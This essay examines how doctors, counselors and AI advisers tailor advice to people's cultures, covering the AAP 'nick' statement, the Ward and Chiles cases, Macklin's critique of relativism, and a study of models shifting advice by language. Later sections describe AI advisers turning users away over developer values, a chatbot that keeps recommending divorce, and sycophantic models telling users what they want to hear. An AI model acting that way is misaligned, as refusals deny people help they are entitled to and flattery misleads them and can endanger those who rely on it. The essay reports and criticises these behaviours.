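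The argument was that a family refused outright may take the girl abroad, where someone may cut her far more severely. A doctor who offers a nick might keep the family's trust and prevent this. The academy pointed out that a nick was much less extensive than the circumcision of newborn boys, which American doctors perform routinely.

Opponents replied that a doctor who nicks a girl lends medicine's authority to the idea that her body needs cutting. The girl gets no medical benefit and can't consent. Federal law had banned the practice since 1996, and campaigners in countries where it is common were trying to end it completely, so an American exception could weaken their case. About a month after publishing the statement, the academy withdrew it and said it opposed all forms of female genital cutting.

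This compromise was much harder to defend than the New Zealand sleeping pods, which let Māori parents keep their babies in bed with them and removed most of the danger. One reason is that a nick would have reduced the injury but kept the act that opponents considered wrong. Nobody had good evidence on whether it would have saved any girls from a worse injury.

The comparison with circumcision remains awkward for the academy, which lets parents decide whether to circumcise their sons, partly for reasons of religion and custom. The academy can cite some medical benefits, but a critic may still suspect that American doctors tolerate the cutting of boys mostly because they are used to it.

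### Counselors who object to a client's goals

In counseling, the conflict can come from the adviser's own values. In 2009, Julea Ward was training as a school counselor at Eastern Michigan University when she received the file of a client who wanted help with depression. The client had earlier sought counseling about a same-sex relationship, and Ward believed on religious grounds that she could not affirm such a relationship. Before meeting the client, she asked her supervisor whether to refer the client to someone else. The university held a disciplinary hearing and expelled her.

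She sued, in a case first known as *Ward v. Wilbanks*. A federal district court sided with the university in 2010. In 2012 an appeals court revived her claim because a jury could conclude that the university had punished her for her religious beliefs rather than for breaking a rule. At the time, the profession's code of ethics allowed some referrals based on values. For example, counselors could refer terminally ill clients elsewhere if they did not want to help them explore options for ending their lives. The two sides settled later that year. The university paid her $75,000 and removed the expulsion from her record.

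Ward's position is defensible because a client may be better off with a counselor who does not secretly disapprove of them, and because she was open about her limits before she could do any harm. But a depressed client may take a referral as another rejection, and a small town may have no other counselor. School counselors also can't choose which students come to them.

The American Counseling Association's 2014 code bars members from referring a client elsewhere solely because of the counselor's own values. Counselors at risk of imposing those values should get training. They should still refer clients whom they lack the skill to help. The code thus requires counselors to put a client's values ahead of their own, but not ahead of the profession's standards.

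*Chiles v. Salazar* tested how far a state can enforce the profession's standard. Kaley Chiles, a Christian counselor, challenged a 2019 Colorado law that barred licensed therapists from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, known as conversion therapy. The main American medical and psychological associations oppose the practice, citing a lack of good evidence that it works and some evidence of harm, including higher rates of attempted suicide. Chiles argued that she used only talk therapy, and only with clients who had chosen these goals themselves, often for religious reasons.

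In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles. It held that Colorado's law, as applied to talk therapy, restricted speech based on viewpoint, because a counselor could help a teenager accept a same-sex attraction but could not help one who wanted to reduce it. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, which had to apply a much stricter test.

The ruling concerned what a state may forbid, not whether conversion therapy works, and a counselor who offers it still has to be honest with clients about the evidence. A 16-year-old's wish to live by his church's teaching is a value that a counselor should take seriously. If he also believes that therapy can change whom he is attracted to, that is a factual belief, and the counselor can respect his religion without confirming that belief.

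An AI adviser can make something like an improper referral when it refuses to discuss a topic and tells the user to see a professional. That response is often right when a user describes chest pain. But a woman might ask for help comparing two men her parents have proposed as husbands. If the AI could help but refers her elsewhere because it treats arranged marriage as suspect, it is turning her away over its developer's values.

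### Whether the standard is itself cultural

All these rules assume that a professional may sometimes hold to a standard that the person's culture rejects. Ethical relativists reject this assumption because they believe no standard outside a culture can show that its practices are wrong. Ruth Macklin, an American bioethicist, argued against ethical relativism in *Ethical Relativism in a Multicultural Society* (1998) and in a book the following year.

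Macklin agreed that respect for diversity requires tolerance, but warned that too much tolerance can harm patients. She wanted advisers to work out which values are relative to a culture and which rest on a principle that holds everywhere. People in different countries greet each other by bowing, shaking hands or kissing, and none of them is mistaken, but a custom that injures a child is just as harmful when many people approve of it.

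In her account, a universal principle need not require the same behavior everywhere. Respect for persons may lead a doctor to tell one patient everything and another nothing, if that is what each has chosen. So someone who believes in universal principles can still tailor most of what an adviser does to the person.

Relativism is also a poor basis for the tolerance that attracts people to it. If right means whatever a culture approves, then an intolerant culture does nothing wrong when it persecutes a minority. Likewise, a hospital whose own culture approved of ignoring every Navajo objection would do nothing wrong by ignoring them. Relativism also has difficulty accounting for people who dissent from their own culture. Mrs. K. M. belonged to the same community as her husband, and a doctor who deferred to "her culture" would in practice have deferred to him.

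Macklin's critics say that what professionals call universal is often one culture's custom stated in general terms. They can hold this view without believing that anything goes. In *Questioning Our Principles*, Sargent and Smith-Morris argued that the individualistic idea of autonomy is a Euro-American value that doctors can't ethically apply in every setting. American consent procedures assume an adult who weighs the facts and signs alone, but many people do not think of themselves this way. A father can be autonomous and still ask how his illness will affect his children before he considers what he wants for himself.

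On this view, the standard can also do harm. *Negotiating a Request for Nondisclosure*, written for family doctors, warns that a bias toward truth-telling can alienate patients who do not want distressing news, as well as their families. If doctors keep describing a Navajo patient's death to him and he stops coming to the hospital because of it, he loses treatment through a principle meant to protect him. American doctors mostly hid cancer diagnoses in 1961, and calling truth-telling a universal principle does not explain why American doctors today should judge families who do the same.

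Kleinman's questions for doctors include what the patient and family think caused the illness. Sargent and Smith-Morris proposed adapting these questions to decisions, so a doctor would ask how the patient and family normally make an important choice.

This reply is very persuasive against a rule that every patient must hear everything and decide alone. It is less persuasive against a rule that every patient may choose how much to hear, because that rule lets a patient hand the decision to her family. *Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* makes the related point that preferences vary widely within both individualistic and family-centered cultures, so a doctor who relies on that division will tell some Western patients more than they want to know and withhold information from non-Western patients who asked for it.

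The contrast is also less sharp than both sides sometimes suggest. Medical Xpress (2017) reported on an ethical analysis of an invented case of a Middle Eastern adolescent with incurable cancer. The researchers found that practice varied a lot within Middle Eastern countries as well as between them, and that doctors and families in both the West and the Middle East often stayed silent to protect a child from distress.

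But the critics are right that even the offer is not neutral, because it assumes that the patient should decide when she and her family disagree. An adviser who thinks so should defend this openly as a moral position. The best defense is probably that the patient is the one who will have the operation or die of the disease, a reason that applies wherever she was born.

### Advice that changes with the language

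AI advisers can change their standard without anyone deciding that they should. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (August 2026), Won and Hu gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum. In one condition, the model received the question in one of 12 other languages and answered in that language. In another, it received the English question and answered in English as a "native speaker" of one of those languages, a form of cultural prompting.

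The models also had to choose one of three actions. Confrontation meant raising the problem directly with the other person or someone in authority. Redirection meant a less direct approach, such as mediation or compromise. Disengagement meant pausing or avoiding contact.

| Action chosen | English question, no persona | English question, native-speaker persona | Question in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
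| Confrontation | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Redirection | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| Disengagement | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |

Changing the language lowered the share of confrontational choices by 5.3 percentage points, while the persona lowered it by 1.8. So a developer who tests a model in English with personas would see about a third of the change that speakers of other languages get.

In one example, a user complained that her boyfriend always answered criticism with "I didn't mean to." When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested telling him that she hoped he would not hear her words as an attack. When it answered in English in the persona of a Korean speaker, it suggested that she demand he take responsibility. Across the study, answers in the persona of another language's speaker used more warm and sociable words than answers written in that language, but gave less attention to the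 other person's feelings and less help with planning what to do.

Won and Hu warned that these results are not evidence about real communities. Nobody checked whether Korean speakers would prefer the Korean answer, and the questions came from an English forum, so they may describe problems as English speakers see them. Machine translation could also have changed some meanings, although the main pattern held when the researchers kept only the most faithful translations. GPT-4o scored the style of the answers, including its own, though a second model mostly agreed with its scores on a smaller sample.

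A difference of five points is small, but it shows one level of tailoring affecting another. The user chose a language, and the model also changed the action it recommended. The change might be good advice if direct confrontation goes worse where that language is spoken. It might also be an accident of the training text, and a bilingual user in Seoul can't tell which. Developers should at least check that warnings stay the same across languages. If the boyfriend had threatened her, she should get the same safety advice in Korean and in English.

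AI models sometimes apply one culture's standard to people from another. Hua and colleagues mention a reproductive health chatbot in urban India that gave individualistic advice about contraception that ignored the family's role in the decision, even though its developers had written extensive instructions. George Mikros, a professor at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, described a video in which a Kuwaiti expert asked an AI assistant about complex marital problems. The assistant kept recommending divorce and barely changed its advice when prompted with Islamic teaching.

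One video can't show how often this happens. Mikros acknowledged that divorce is sometimes the right advice, and it may have been in some of those cases. He proposed that users be able to ask for advice within a tradition "unless safety is at risk." This would let a couple hear about mediation by relatives before they hear about lawyers. But the exception has to be broad enough that a wife whose husband beats her learns where she can go, even if she asked only for advice on patience.

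### What the developers have published

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to "fairly describe significant views" on questions where people disagree. A model may point out that a request seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, but should then respect the user's decision. It may also sympathize with a user's opinion, but "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user."

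Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude, in a passage on pluralism, to help people "on their own terms" and to be wary of "flattening the world's diversity." Claude should respect people's choices, including ones it would not make itself. The constitution's honesty standard is stricter than that of many human professions because it rules out even white lies. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic," though it may choose what to emphasize and frame it with compassion.

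Both companies therefore allow a lot of tailoring in manner, reasons and options, but very little in what is presented as true. Either test would allow Hudgings's sentence about people with heart infections, but not a doctor's false assurance to Mrs. K. M.

The documents don't settle harder cases, such as a son asking an AI to help him write to his mother that her tumor is an ulcer. The AI would not be lying to the son, so a rule about its own honesty doesn't determine whether it should help. Respect for autonomy doesn't determine this either, until someone decides whether the son's autonomy or the mother's should count. The AI could follow Freedman by declining to write the false diagnosis and offering to help the son ask his mother, or her doctor, how much she wants to know.

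Published principles also describe only how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI intended its models to help people with widely different values, but GPT-5.2 accommodated few of the norms that simulated patients had plainly described.

### Telling people what they want to hear

The more an adviser adapts to a person, the more easily it can start to flatter them. Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too agreeable. The company partly blamed the weight it had given to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

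Flattery can look like respect when a person's cultural values are involved. Suppose a father writes that his daughter has bacterial pneumonia and that his church relies on prayer. An AI that tells him his faith will be enough may sound more respectful than one that says she needs antibiotics, and he may rate it higher, but it would leave the girl in danger. An AI can instead take his prayers seriously, mention that many devout people both pray and use medicine, and tell him clearly that she could die without treatment.

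An AI is just as likely to flatter users who share its default values. When a young American writes that her parents are controlling, an AI may immediately agree and suggest that she cut contact, even though it has only her account. This advice repeats her culture's standard answer, though people wouldn't call it cultural tailoring.

Advisers need to take particular care with the reasons they give, because they can choose reasons to persuade as well as to inform. An adviser can honestly tell a Muslim patient that Islamic teaching excuses people from a fast that would harm them, since this is true and may matter to her. Inventing a religious ruling because she is likely to obey it would be manipulative. Developers can check for some of this manipulation by giving a model the same medical facts while varying the user's faith and hopes. The risk the model states should stay the same, though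 its tone, examples and options may vary.

The AI should therefore respond warmly to the woman who wants to hear that she can safely fast on gliclazide, but it shouldn't give her that assurance. It can acknowledge what the month means to her, mention the exemption for illness, and repeat that she should call her doctor or pharmacist before taking the first tablet. Her husband or imam could join that conversation if she likes. If she still decides to fast, that is her decision, and the AI should help her do it less dangerously by telling her to check her blood sugar during the day and break the fast if it falls below 70 mg/dL.
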